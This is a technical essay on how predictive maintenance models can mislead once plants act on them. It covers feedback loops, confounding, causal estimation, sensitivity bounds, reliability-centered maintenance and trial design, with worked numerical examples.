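Once a plant acts on a model, its failures start to reflect the new schedule, and engineers may naturally want to check whether the model still ranks machines well. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC means after such a change in policy. They consider a threshold rule that replaces a policy of treating everyone or no one. They call a model *harmful* if some group does worse under the new rule than before, and *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment.

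A model can be both accurate and harmful. In the paper's example, a hospital used to give radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and now gives it only to those with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond to it better. They die sooner, the survival gap between them and patients with slower-growing tumours widens, and the model appears to have improved. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, the AUC of such harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

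In maintenance the usual rule is to service the machines with the highest predicted risk of failure, which changes what the signals mean.

| Old policy | AUC after servicing only high scorers | What happened to failures |
|---|---|---|
| Every machine got the service | Falls | They rose |
| Every machine got the service | Rises | They fell |
| No machine got the service | Falls | They fell |
| No machine got the service | Rises | They rose |

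The top row applies to cutting maintenance. Machines with high risk scores keep their service and fail as often as before, while those with low scores lose it and fail more often if it was helping them. The two groups' failure rates move closer together, so the AUC falls. It would rise only if the service had been causing failures among the low-scoring machines, perhaps through careless reassembly.

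Suppose a plant services all of its 1,000 machines. Half are a type with a 10% annual failure rate, and half are a type with a 4% rate. The plant stops servicing the second type, and that type's failure rate doubles to 8%. Total failures rise from 70 to 90 a year, and the AUC drops from about 0.62 to 0.53.

An engineer who sees only the drop may conclude that the model is out of date and needs retraining. But in a plant that used to service nothing, the same drop would mean that service was preventing failures among the high-scoring machines. The AUC can also fall for other reasons, such as a change in the mix of machines, which the theorem assumes stays constant. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer their table as a way to judge afterwards whether a model did harm, and don't recommend it as a plan for testing new ones. The table also counts only additional failures as harm, and an operator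 may reasonably accept a few more cheap failures in return for a large saving.

The pump example falls outside the theorem because the old policy gave corrosive and clean pumps different care and the new one treats them alike, but the direction is still the same. When the corrosive pumps move to standard care, the model's AUC falls from about 0.55 to 0.29, far worse than chance. Comparing predicted and actual failures by duty type would be even clearer, since the model predicts eight failures among the corrosive pumps and 80 occur.

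That comparison tests calibration, the match between predicted and actual failure rates. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, then either the treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference to outcomes. They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions. That seems too harsh for maintenance. Dropping a service that prevented nothing saves money, and the operator would hope to see calibration hold steady afterward.

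### Late and missing warnings

Failures among the corrosive pumps would give an early warning. If they were spread evenly over the year, six or seven pumps would fail in the first month, nearly as many as previously failed in a whole year. The signal is much weaker in the plant with 1,000 machines. Even after a full year on each policy, the drop in AUC is only a little more than twice its standard error, so a cautious analyst might wait for more data.

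Slow wear delays the warning further. Suppose a plant has 100 machines that each run 4,000 hours a year, all with new parts that follow the earlier wear-out curve. The plant used to replace these parts at 2,000 hours and now waits until 6,000.

| Time since the change | Expected failures, old interval | Expected failures, new interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 12 months | 1.6 | 6.2 |
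| 18 months | 2.4 | 19.4 |

For the first six months the two schedules are identical, because no part has passed its old replacement age. A review at that point would find no extra failures, and a review a few days later would also find a saving of about 100 parts. If the company then extended the new interval to its other plants, they would all be running on worn parts by the time failures rose at the first plant.

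Balcarcel and colleagues likewise note that hospital models are especially prone to such feedback when a long time passes between the prediction and the outcome.

When disasters are rare, the plant may never get the warning. Even if it tests the 40 shutdown valves only once in five years, there is a 42% chance that no accident happens in that time. Without a failure, the plant can't calculate an AUC. With one or two failures, the AUC would be almost meaningless, and even that many is unacceptable if each could kill someone.

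### The retraining loop

Developers often retrain a model on recent data when its accuracy drops, but by then the model has influenced those data. Researchers call this *performative prediction*, meaning that a prediction changes the outcomes that later models learn from. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on the subject and distinguishes self-fulfilling loops from self-negating ones, where people's response to a prediction prevents it from coming true.

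When maintenance masks a risk, it creates a loop in which acting on the model's prediction makes the prediction false. The model predicts that pumps handling corrosive fluids are safe, so the plant withdraws their intensive maintenance, and they fail. For example, a plant might reserve intensive maintenance for pumps with a predicted risk above 10% and retrain the model every year on the past year's duty types and failures.

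| Year | Care for corrosive pumps | Failures among them | New predicted risk | Care next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intensive | 8 | 4% | Standard |
| 2 | Standard | 80 | 40% | Intensive |
| 3 | Intensive | 8 | 4% | Standard |
| 4 | Standard | 80 | 40% | Intensive |

The maintenance resumes after every bad year and stops again after every good one. People would presumably step in after the second round if they had also been there for the first and remembered it. With slower wear, the cycle could take a decade.

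Keeping all the old records makes the swings rarer but the first one worse. If the plant has records of twelve good years, one bad year raises the predicted risk only to 6.8%, and a second raises it to 9.1%. The model restores intensive care only after a third bad year, after 216 extra failures. From then on, the average stays near the 10% cut-off, and the corrosive pumps lose intensive care about one year in six.

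A model that starts out accurate can also go wrong this way. Suppose half of all gearboxes with a certain vibration would fail within a year, and a model trained on unrepaired gearboxes correctly predicts this. The crew repairs every gearbox that the model flags, and only 5% of them fail. The model now appears to exaggerate the risk tenfold. After retraining on these results, it predicts 5%, and the crew stops making the repairs. Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same problem in a model that warns of septic shock. Doctors act on the warnings and prevent the shock, so the warnings look like false alarms. The models that lead to the most successful treatment may therefore appear the least accurate.

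Self-fulfilling loops don't correct themselves at all. In another of their examples, a hospital withholds an artificial-lung treatment from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. One group with a predicted chance of 9% is denied the treatment and dies, and the retrained model then predicts a 0% chance for that group. A plant that stops servicing old machines because they are likely to fail soon would see its predictions confirmed in the same way, and might scrap machines that could have run for years.

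The pump plant's loop lasts only as long as maintenance is not an input to the model. After the first bad year, the records include pumps in corrosive service on both the full and the reduced maintenance schedule, so a model given the schedule could learn that the reduced one is dangerous for these pumps and would not recommend the cut again. By then the plant would have had 72 extra failures, which may be tolerable for leaking pumps but not for valves that prevent explosions.

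## Estimating from records what maintenance does

The pump plant in the retraining loop learned how much intensive care had helped by withdrawing it, which led to 72 extra failures. An analyst can sometimes estimate the effect of such a change beforehand from records of similar machines that crews maintained differently. The estimate depends on assumptions about how those crews chose which machines to service, and the records alone can't confirm all of those assumptions.

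### The question in symbols

Let x stand for a machine's recorded features, such as its type and age, and t for a level of maintenance, such as four visits a year. Vanderschueren and colleagues write F(t) for the failure rate the machine would have at level t. Statisticians call this a *potential outcome*. A machine has one potential outcome for every level of maintenance, but it gets only one level, so the others stay unknown. An operator who wants to change the schedule needs the average for machines with the same features:

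E[F(t) | X = x]

A model that simply takes maintenance as an input estimates something else:

E[F | X = x, T = t]

This is the average failure rate of machines with features x that actually got level t. When t is no extra service, the first quantity is 17% in the factory with rough machines, and the second is only 9.2%. Rijsdijk and colleagues write the same distinction as Pr(Y | X) and Pr(Y | do(X)), where "do" means that someone sets X rather than just observes it.

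### Three assumptions

To get from the records to F(t), Vanderschueren and colleagues need three assumptions, which are standard in this kind of work.

*Consistency* means that a machine recorded at maintenance level t shows the outcome F(t). It fails if clients don't follow the provider's schedule, or if crews sign off visits that never happened, as at the British utility that had done only about a quarter of its recorded work. A visit must also mean the same work at every site. If "service" means changing a seal at one site and greasing at another, F(4) has no single meaning.

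*Overlap* means that every kind of machine had some chance of getting each level of maintenance. Vanderschueren and colleagues give the example of a provider that always makes at least ten visits per running period (a fixed number of running hours) to machines over five years old. Nobody could learn from that provider's records how machines that old do with fewer than ten visits. An analyst can check overlap by counting the machines of each kind at each level of maintenance, but the counts shrink quickly as the analyst considers more features. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 kinds of machine, so 4,000 contracts would average about four per kind.

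*No hidden confounders* means that, among machines with the same recorded features, those that got more maintenance were otherwise as prone to failure as the rest. This assumption does not hold if the provider visited machines at dusty sites more often and didn't record the site.

Records from one plant can't confirm this assumption, because infinitely many causal structures with unobserved variables fit the same observed data (Reddy and Balasubramanian, 2024). Their paper, *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts*, compares data from several settings where something about the causes has changed. Suppose a sister plant with the same mix of machines gives extra service to every second serial number. There, 8.5% of the machines given extra service fail, compared with 17% of the others. At the first plant, where technicians choose which machines get extra service, the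 figures are 12.4% and 9.2%. If the plants are otherwise alike, this difference would show that something unrecorded had guided the technicians' choices.

With only one plant, an analyst has to ask people. Vanderschueren and colleagues suggest that the people who made the past maintenance decisions can judge whether the data include everything they based those decisions on. A technician at the factory with rough machines could answer that quickly.

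### Adjusting for a recorded cause

Suppose that factory had recorded roughness. An analyst could then estimate the failure rate at each level of service by averaging over the two kinds of machine:

failure rate if all machines got t = Σ (failure rate of kind u at level t) × (share of kind u in the factory)

Half the machines are rough and half are smooth, so the estimates are:

- with extra service: 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 2% = 8.5%
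- without it: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 4% = 17%

The true effect of service is therefore to halve failures. The misleading figure of 12.4% comes from the same failure rates, weighted differently because 80% of the serviced machines were rough.

Another method reaches the same answer by weighting each machine by one over its chance of getting the care it got. Rough machines had an 80% chance of service and smooth machines had a 20% chance, so each serviced rough machine counts as 1.25 machines and each serviced smooth machine counts as five. The 60 failures among serviced rough machines then count as 75, and the 2 among serviced smooth machines count as 10, for a total of 85 per 1,000.

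*A Structural Causal Model for Electronic Device Reliability* (2025) derives a formula of this kind for electronic devices and shows that including the recorded confounder is enough to remove the bias.

The recorded cause has to be accurate, though. Suppose the factory installs a sensor that misclassifies one machine in five, equally often for serviced and unserviced machines. Adjusting for the sensor's reading gives 11.4% with service and 11.3% without. An analyst who believed this adjustment had solved the roughness problem would conclude that the service does nothing.

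No adjustment is possible for the pump plant. The formula needs the failure rate of corrosive-duty pumps on standard care, and the plant had no such pumps. The weighting method also fails, because it divides by the probability that a corrosive-duty pump received standard care, which was zero. A flexible model will still produce an estimate for these pumps, but that estimate relies on the strong and unverifiable assumption that the model extrapolates correctly, as *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) explains.

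### Servicing triggered by sensors

So far, each machine has had one level of maintenance. But many plants repeatedly decide how much maintenance to do, using readings that earlier maintenance has influenced. This creates a problem that a single adjustment can't solve.

Suppose a plant greases half its machines in January, chosen at random. In February, 20% of the greased machines vibrate, compared with 60% of the others. The crew then services 80% of the vibrating machines and 20% of the quiet ones. A vibrating machine has a 40% chance of failing by December without service and a 20% chance with it. For a quiet machine, the chances are 10% and 5%. Greasing has no effect except through vibration.

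| Care given to all machines | Share vibrating in February | Failures by December |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 28% |
| Greasing only | 20% | 16% |
| February service only | 60% | 14% |
| Both | 20% | 8% |

An analyst who doesn't adjust for vibration will underrate the February service, because vibration is a confounder for it. Among machines that weren't greased, 17.9% of those serviced in February fail, compared with 18.2% of the rest, so a service that halves failures looks nearly useless. Adjusting for vibration corrects this estimate but makes the January greasing appear to do nothing, because vibration is a mediator that accounts for all of greasing's benefit.

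The epidemiologist James Robins extended the theory of potential outcomes to such sequences in 1986 and 1987, according to *Marginal Structural Models for Time-varying Endogenous Treatments* (2018). His method, *g-computation*, works forward in time. With no care, 60% of the machines would vibrate, and 40% of those would fail. The other 40% would stay quiet, and 10% of those would fail. The overall failure rate would therefore be 28%.

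*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* uses the same method to evaluate rules that respond to readings. If the plant stopped greasing and serviced every vibrating machine in February but no quiet ones, the failure rate would be 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10%, or 16%. Servicing the quiet machines as well would lower the rate only to 14%.

The three assumptions now have to hold at every decision. The analyst needs the readings the crew had at each one, and crews must sometimes have acted differently given the same history.

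The number of possible histories also grows fast. With 12 monthly yes-or-no decisions there are 4,096 schedules, so most plants will have few or no machines on any one of them. Marginal structural models make the problem manageable by combining weighting with a simplified formula for the outcome. A common version, which *Optimal Balancing of Time-Dependent Confounders for Marginal Structural Models* (2018) gives as an example, counts the treatments and assumes that each one changes the outcome by the same amount. For a machine, this would mean that changing a seal a week after installation has the same effect as changing it just before it fails.

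### The study of 4,000 service contracts

Vanderschueren and colleagues considered only the average frequency of visits and left sequences of maintenance decisions to future work. Their study is still a useful test of what causal methods can do with industrial records.

Visit frequencies in the contracts ran from 0 to 20 per running period. The formula behind the simulated failures is:

failures at t visits = 9 × σ(b − 0.1 × e × t + noise)

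Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The machine's recorded characteristics determine b, its tendency to fail without visits, and e, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much each visit helps. A similar formula generated the overhauls. The researchers used half the contracts for training, each with one visit frequency and one outcome, as in ordinary records. They used a quarter for testing, where they could calculate each contract's outcome at every frequency.

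The causal method, SCIGAN, trains two neural networks against each other. One generates outcomes for visit frequencies that a machine did not have, and the other learns to distinguish the generated outcomes from the recorded ones. Once the generated outcomes are good enough, they fill the gaps in the records, and a third network is trained on the completed records. The study compared this method with an ordinary network and with a version of SCIGAN that sets one schedule for all machines.

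| Method | Corrects for past choices | Schedule for each machine | Cost above the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCIGAN | Yes | Yes | 7% |
| Ordinary network | No | Yes | 11% |
| SCIGAN, one schedule for all | Yes | No | 24% |

These are averages over five runs, with a spread of 1, 2 and 4 percentage points respectively. Vanderschueren and colleagues attribute the remaining 7% to limited data and noise. Correcting for bias clearly helped, but tailoring the schedule to each machine helped more. The ordinary network did not correct for the bias and still did much better than the corrected method with a single schedule.

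The simulation has no hidden confounder. The researchers could easily set up a harder test by keeping a machine's age in the formula that generates failures but removing it from the data the models learn from. Consistency also holds automatically in a simulation. In the runs where the researchers controlled the strength of the bias, every frequency from 0 to 20 stayed possible for every machine, so there was always some overlap, though little for certain combinations. The study therefore shows that the method works when its assumptions are true, but nobody knows whether they are true of the provider's contracts.

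One reason for doubt is that the visit frequency is a count over the whole contract. If the provider added visits after a breakdown, failures would have affected maintenance as well as being affected by it. The study's causal diagram has no arrow from failures to maintenance, and simulated failures can't reveal whether there should be one.

The study also counts only the costs of ordinary breakdowns. Its formula can't produce more than nine failures per running period, while the real contracts had as many as 185. Every failure costs the same amount, on average 104 in rescaled euros, and a visit costs 73. If the rescaling kept the proportions, a failure cost only 1.4 times as much as a visit, so a schedule with far too few visits would not be very expensive. The study also reports that the ordinary network more often chose schedules that cost much more than the best one for a particular machine,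 which can't be seen from an average of 11%.

*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* proves with a small example that strategies with the same average cost can differ in how likely they are to exceed a budget. In maintenance terms, suppose that under one strategy a single coin toss decides whether a machine gets two overhauls or none, and under another, two separate tosses each decide one overhaul. Both strategies average one overhaul per machine. But if the budget covers only one, the first strategy exceeds it half the time and the second a quarter of the time. The paper's method therefore limits the probability of going over budget. Similarly, anyone scheduling relief valve tests would need to know the probability of an accident, which they can't infer from a low average cost.

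### Roads as a real case

Vanderschueren and colleagues believed they were the first to use causal inference to optimise maintenance. Road engineers had already used it to estimate the effects of maintenance. *Average Treatment Effect for Modeling Maintenance Work*, published in 2010, estimates the effect of new surface layers on highways and points out that ordinary regressions are less reliable because engineers don't choose road sections for resurfacing at random.

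*Accounting for Endogeneity in Maintenance Decisions and Overlay Thickness* (Gayah and Madanat, 2017) provides the best real evidence of how engineers make maintenance decisions. It uses Washington State records from 1983 to 1999 on 48,484 tenth-of-a-mile sections of road. Engineers were more likely to resurface or treat rougher sections, and they laid thicker surfaces on rough roads and on roads with heavy traffic. These choices create confounding by indication when the records are used to estimate how maintenance affects measured wear.

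Gayah and Madanat corrected for this by first modelling the engineers' decisions. They predicted the thickness of each surface layer from traffic, earlier roughness, time since the last maintenance and minimum temperature, and used the prediction in place of the actual thickness. They also estimated the probability of each type of work and added a correction term based on it. In the resulting model, thicker layers slow the growth of roughness. They consider the model's values more realistic than those of earlier studies that used the same data.

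This method can work even if the engineers saw something the records lack. But it needs an *instrument*, a factor that influences the thickness of the layer and affects wear only through that thickness. Earlier roughness and temperature can't be instruments, since they are also in the model of wear. That leaves mainly the current year's traffic, which presumably wears out the road as well, although the model does include cumulative traffic. Nobody knows the true effect of a thicker layer on these roads, so "more realistic" is an engineer's judgement.

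### Benchmarks without maintenance

A benchmark should make such judgements easier, but few industrial benchmarks contain the information needed for this. The study by Dhande and colleagues is a good example, because its title presents it as a comparison of causal and correlational AI. The random forest scored 70.8% and the causal model 66.4%, which might suggest that causal reasoning lowers performance by a few points.

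The data can't support a conclusion about maintenance either way. They are synthetic, and none of the six features describing each machine (air temperature, process temperature, rotational speed, torque, tool wear and machine type) is a maintenance decision. Maintenance affects only the failure label. When a tool reaches a randomly chosen amount of wear, a second random draw decides whether it fails or gets replaced. The tool failed in 46 of 120 cases. Since nothing about the machine influences that draw, there is no confounding for a causal model to correct.

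The comparison represents the effect of maintenance only through the costs it assigns to each outcome. A missed failure costs $25,000, a correctly predicted one $5,000 and a false alarm $500. This assumes that a service visit after a correct alarm always prevents the breakdown. At these costs, even a perfect model would save only 80%, so the two results are closer to the maximum than they look.

"Causal" in this benchmark means that the model has a separate equation for each way a machine can fail. This could help a crew diagnose problems. In one test set, the model identified the right cause for all 62 failures from heat, power or overstrain, but for only one of the three tool-wear failures it detected. However, a crew could know why a machine is about to fail without knowing how often it would fail with half the servicing. All five authors work for Causify AI, which sells causal AI, so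 they have an interest in the comparison, although they report that their own type of model came behind three others on cost.

NASA's widely used C-MAPSS jet-engine benchmark also contains no maintenance actions. The 2026 paper that uses it to study overhaul scheduling states that its maintenance experiment does not test whether the three assumptions can hold for this kind of data.

*Uncovering Causal Relation Shifts in Event Sequences under Out-of-Domain Interventions* (2025) uses a dataset that does include maintenance, with hourly readings from 100 machines and records of scheduled component replacements. The true effect of those replacements is unknown, so the researchers could only check how well their model fitted the recorded events.

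### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

An analyst who suspects a hidden confounder but can't measure it can still work out how much it could distort the estimate. This is called *sensitivity analysis*, and it grew out of the argument over smoking. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested in 1958 that some unobserved factor might explain why smokers got more lung cancer, and Jerome Cornfield and others calculated how strong such a factor would need to be to do so.

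Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, give a general version. It needs two numbers. Let a be how many times as common the hidden cause is among treated cases as among untreated ones, and b how many times it multiplies the risk. The two numbers make up a factor:

B = (a × b) / (a + b − 1)

true risk ratio ≥ observed risk ratio / B

In the factory with rough machines, 12.4% of serviced machines fail and 9.2% of unserviced ones do, an observed risk ratio of 1.35. Roughness is four times as common among serviced machines (80% against 20%) and makes a machine 7.5 times as likely to fail. B is therefore 30 / 10.5, or 2.86, and the true ratio could be as low as 1.35 / 2.86, or 0.47. The true ratio is 0.5. An analyst who knew the two roughness ratios, 4 and 7.5, would see that the service might be preventing half of failures even though it seems to raise them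 by a third.

With only 1,000 machines, chance adds to the uncertainty, and the 95% confidence interval for the observed ratio runs from 0.94 to 1.93. Dividing both ends by B, as Ding and VanderWeele recommend, gives a lower bound between 0.33 and 0.68, depending on B.

The analyst can also turn the calculation round and ask what it would take to explain the apparent harm away. If a and b are equal, both have to be at least

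R + √(R × (R − 1))

where R is the observed ratio. For 1.35 this comes to about 2.0. A hidden cause that doubles the risk and is twice as common among serviced machines would be enough. Technicians choose machines because something seems wrong with them, so a cause of that strength is easy to believe in. An apparent harm of this size is therefore very weak grounds for cutting a service.

The same method applies when maintenance looks better than it is. In the company with one well-run and one badly run plant, the observed ratio was 8% to 17%, or 0.47. Machines at the badly run plant were four times as common in the unserviced group and four times as likely to fail, so B is 16 / 7, or 2.29. When a treatment seems protective, the analyst multiplies the observed ratio by B, which here gives an upper limit of 1.08. Because this limit is above 1, the service may have no effect, which was the case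 in that example.

Ding and VanderWeele acknowledge that "without assumptions" in their title needs some care. The inequality holds for any hidden cause or combination of causes, and it needs no particular formula for how they act, but choosing 4 and 7.5 is still an assumption. In a factory, the numbers could come from asking technicians how often they service machines that sound wrong, or from inspecting a sample of both groups. These estimates will be rough, so it is more honest to give a range of values than a single pair.

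Later work has adapted the idea to other situations. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) offers bounds that can be tighter and require one fewer number. *Sensitivity Analysis for Marginal Structural Models* (Bonvini, 2022) covers treatments that vary in amount or over time, which suits visit frequencies and sensor-triggered servicing. One of its models assumes that hidden confounding affects only a fraction of cases, which would fit a plant where a computer schedules maintenance for most machines and technicians overrule it for some.

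### Worst-case bounds for untried schedules

This kind of sensitivity analysis needs some machines at each level of maintenance, but the plant's corrosive-duty pumps are all at the same level. The analyst can still estimate a range for the effect of maintenance on these pumps by considering every possible value of their failure rate at the other level.

If the plant put all its pumps on standard care, the 800 clean-duty pumps would have 64 failures a year, as they do now. The 200 corrosive-duty pumps could have any number from 0 to 200, counting each pump at most once. The plant's total would therefore be between 64 and 264. Economists call such limits Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who published them in 1990. The present total is 72, so the records can't show whether the change would raise or lower failures.

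Engineering knowledge can narrow the range.

| Assumption about corrosive-duty pumps on standard care | Plant's failures a year |
|---|---|
| None | 64 to 264 |
| They fail at least as often as they do with intensive care | 72 to 264 |
| They fail at least as often as clean-duty pumps on standard care | 80 to 264 |

The last assumption is only that a corrosive liquid damages a pump at least as much as clean water does. Hardly any engineer would dispute it, and it is enough to rule out the model's advice, because it implies that moving these pumps to standard care would cause at least eight extra failures a year. The true total, 144, is well inside the range, but a manager doesn't need to know it to see that this cut in maintenance won't reduce failures.

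The assumption that less maintenance never prevents failures may be wrong. Vanderschueren and colleagues cite a category in the maintenance literature where the work itself makes a machine fail. Some assumptions of this kind can be tested. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, use trial data from one medical prediction model to bound the effect of another. They assume, among other things, that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one, and they provide tests that could disprove this. They warn that passing the tests doesn't prove the assumption true.

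Khan and colleagues get narrower bounds by assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes. Suppose a plant has given standard care to some pumps handling up to 2 grams of grit per litre, and 10% of the pumps on standard care at 2 grams failed within a year. Pumps with more grit have always had intensive care. If an engineer assumes that each extra gram per litre changes the failure rate on standard care by at most 5 percentage points, the rate for pumps handling 5 grams is at most 25%. If the engineer also assumes that more grit never makes a pump more reliable, the rate is at least 10%.

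Doubling the permitted change to 10 points per gram raises the upper limit to 40%. Khan and colleagues recommend varying the permitted change to show how much the conclusion depends on the assumption. On two partly simulated examples, their bounds contained the true value and were tighter than bounds without the assumption.

The engineer has to set the permitted change using evidence from outside the failure records, because it describes pumps that nobody has run on standard care. Gradual abrasion may well stay within such a limit. A seal that holds up to 4 grams per litre and tears at 5 would exceed it, and the engineer would have to learn about that tearing point from the seal's manufacturer or a test bench.

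## When less maintenance is right, and how to find out

Operators also need to recognise when advice to cut maintenance is good, because some maintenance achieves nothing and some causes failures. The best evidence comes from airlines, which for decades overhauled equipment at fixed ages because they believed this kept it reliable.

### Nowlan and Heap's study of airline maintenance

In 1961 a task force of US airlines and the FAA, the federal aviation regulator, reported that reliability and the control of overhaul times were "not necessarily directly associated topics". Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* traces a school of maintenance planning back to that report. Stan Nowlan and Howard Heap, two engineers at United Airlines, named the school in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), which they wrote for the US Department of Defense. They found six patterns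 in how the failure rate of aircraft equipment changed with age.

| Failure rate as the item ages | Share of items |
|---|---|
| High at first, then steady, then rising (the "bathtub curve") | 4% |
| Steady, then rising at a clear wear-out age | 2% |
| Rising gradually, with no clear wear-out age | 5% |
| Low when new, then quickly reaching a steady level | 7% |
| Steady throughout | 14% |
| High at first, then falling to a steady level | 68% |

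An age limit is a rule to overhaul or replace an item at a fixed age, whatever its condition. It can prevent failures only if older items fail more often, which was true of the 11% of items in the top three rows. An age limit did not help the other 89%. WBDG, an American guide to building design and upkeep, quotes Nowlan and Heap's conclusion that a policy based only on a maximum age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate".

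Airlines acted on such findings by scheduling fewer overhauls, which saved them a lot of money. The Douglas DC-8 had 339 items with scheduled overhauls, and the later DC-10 had seven. *Management Action Needed in the Department of Defense to Realize Benefits*, a report to Congress by the Comptroller General, the US government's chief auditor, found that the new approach had not made flying less safe. One major airline put its savings at $65 million over five years. When the Navy tried the approach on its P-3 patrol aircraft, scheduled maintenance fell by 40%.

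A model that advises less maintenance may therefore be right. If the airline proportions held in a factory, a program that recommended dropping every age limit would be right for about nine items in ten without having learned anything. So a long run of good advice is weak evidence that a model would recognise the items that do need an age limit.

The finding is also narrower than people sometimes assume. It concerns age limits, so it is no reason to stop greasing a bearing, inspecting a cable or testing a relief valve. It also describes whole items rather than their parts. A pump has many parts that wear out at different ages. Once crews have replaced some of them at various times, the pump can fail at a fairly steady rate even though its seals always wear out at around the same age.

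### Failures caused by the work itself

Nearly three-quarters of the airline items failed most often when they were new or just overhauled. A technician may fit a seal crookedly, let dirt into a bearing or install a faulty new part. STLE's *Sometimes less is better*, an editorial from a society of lubrication engineers, credits Nowlan and Heap with discovering that preventive maintenance raised the failure rate in some cases.

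Suppose a compressor does not wear out, and has a 2% chance of failing in the month after an overhaul and a 0.2% chance in any other month. It has about 2.4 failures per 100 machine-years with no overhauls, 3.3 with one every two years, and 4.2 with one every year. The yearly overhaul costs money and causes 75% more failures than leaving the compressor alone.

In the plant's records, this would look much like confounding by indication. Either way, overhauled compressors fail more often, and soon after the work. With confounding, that can happen because a crew overhauls a rough-sounding machine too late to save it. An analyst can separate the two explanations by looking only at overhauls scheduled by date. Nobody chose those compressors for their condition, so if they fail more in the month after the work than in the month before, the work is the likely cause.

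An operator who refused all advice to do less would keep having these failures. In the earlier cost example, twelve visits a year cost $7,000 per machine, the same as two. Unnecessary work can also injure people, because workers have to reach inside machines to repair them, and restarting equipment after a shutdown can be dangerous. The Texas City refinery exploded during a restart after maintenance.

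### Evidence from ships and submarines

Some of the airline shares differ for other equipment. Reliabilityweb compares the United Airlines figures with two other sets, Broberg's from 1973 and the US Navy's from 1982. In all three sets, only 3–4% of items followed the bathtub curve. But about 20% of the Navy's items had an identifiable wear-out age, which the article attributes partly to corrosion at sea. Most of the Navy's items also lacked the early peak in failures, probably because the Navy tests and runs in its equipment before service.

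A factory that pumps slurry or acid may be closer to the Navy than to an airline.

The Navy's submarine planners have plotted such curves since 1998. For each type of component, they calculate the share that fails at each year of age and fit a straight line to the results. Most components showed no link between age and failure, so the planners deleted many overhauls. Most of the components that showed no link had once been overhauled twice as often, so the earlier extensions of their intervals had apparently done no harm.

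One deleted task was replacing the hydraulic cylinders that work the torpedo tubes on Trident submarines every 160 months. The cylinders' failure rate did not rise with age, and dropping the task avoided $2.3 million in costs. The planners had better evidence than a clean failure log because they had counted fluid leaks, which appear before a cylinder stops working. Crews also still run pressure and timing tests that reveal deterioration early enough for a repair. Reliabilityweb calls the sum a cost avoidance because nobody can project failure rates beyond the ages studied.

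The planners' definition of wear-out suits common, cheap failures better than rare, deadly ones. They counted a component as gradually wearing out only if its yearly failure rate rose by more than 0.3 percentage points per year of age. At that slope, a 10% rate takes 33 years to double, which hardly matters, but a 1% rate would quadruple in ten years and still not count. For failures that affect safety and that no monitoring can catch, the article recommends extending the maintenance interval rather than deleting the task.

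Even a component that wears out may not need its overhaul. An air dehydrator on the submarines failed more often as it aged, but an engineer who compared overhauled units with new ones found that another overhaul would improve reliability very little.

### Age exploration

Nowlan and Heap's method for safely finding a longer interval is called *age exploration*. An engineer picks a few units, including some in the harshest duty, and lets them run somewhat past the current interval while the rest stay on it. The crew then opens the chosen units and measures their wear. If the wear leaves enough margin, a few units go further. The other units move only to an interval the measurements already support.

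Suppose a plant replaces pump seals at 2,000 hours, and a seal leaks once 2.0 mm of its lip has worn away. The plant tries longer intervals on ten seals at a time.

| Interval tried | Average wear | Worst wear | Failures | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 0.4 mm | 0.6 mm | 0 of 10 | Try 3,000 hours |
| 3,000 hours | 0.6 mm | 0.9 mm | 0 of 10 | Try 4,000 hours |
| 4,000 hours | 1.1 mm | 1.7 mm | 0 of 10 | Return to 3,000 hours |

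The worst wear grew by 0.8 mm between 3,000 and 4,000 hours, compared with 0.3 mm over the previous thousand. Another thousand hours at that pace would take it to 2.5 mm, well past the point where seals leak. The failure column is the same in every row, so a manager who had only that column would have tried 5,000 hours.

Ten units without a failure are weak evidence that failure is unlikely, because the chance of failure could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The part in the earlier wear-out example has a 6.2% chance of failing by 4,000 hours, almost eight times its chance by 2,000. Yet ten such parts would all survive to 4,000 hours about half the time. Measuring wear gives information about every part, including those that would have lasted much longer.

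Age exploration would also have exposed the masked risk in the pump plant. Putting five of the 200 corrosive-duty pumps on standard care for a year would have led to about two failures, compared with 72 extra failures when all 200 lost their intensive care. Even in the unlikely case that none failed, their seals would have shown the corrosion.

The method works only for damage that someone can measure and that grows slowly enough to catch. It won't help with an electronic card that fails without warning, or a seal that stays sound until the day it tears. A sample of ten seals may also miss the one pump in fifty with a bent shaft. Inspections also cause some failures themselves, because opening a machine can damage it.

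### Randomised and staggered trials

Where failures have minor consequences, an operator can compare two maintenance intervals directly by assigning machines to them at random. A machine's hidden condition then cannot influence how much maintenance it gets, and every kind of machine can appear in both groups. In the factory with rough machines, the records made extra service look harmful when it actually halves failures. A trial with about 240 of the factory's 1,000 machines in each group would probably have revealed this.

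The size of a trial depends on the failure rates p and q at the two intervals. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the usual approximation is:

machines per group = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

| Yearly failure rate, present interval | Longer interval | Machines per group | Expected failures in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
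| 4% | 40% | About 20 | About 9 |
| 4% | 8% | About 550 | About 66 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 | About 69 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 | About 70 |

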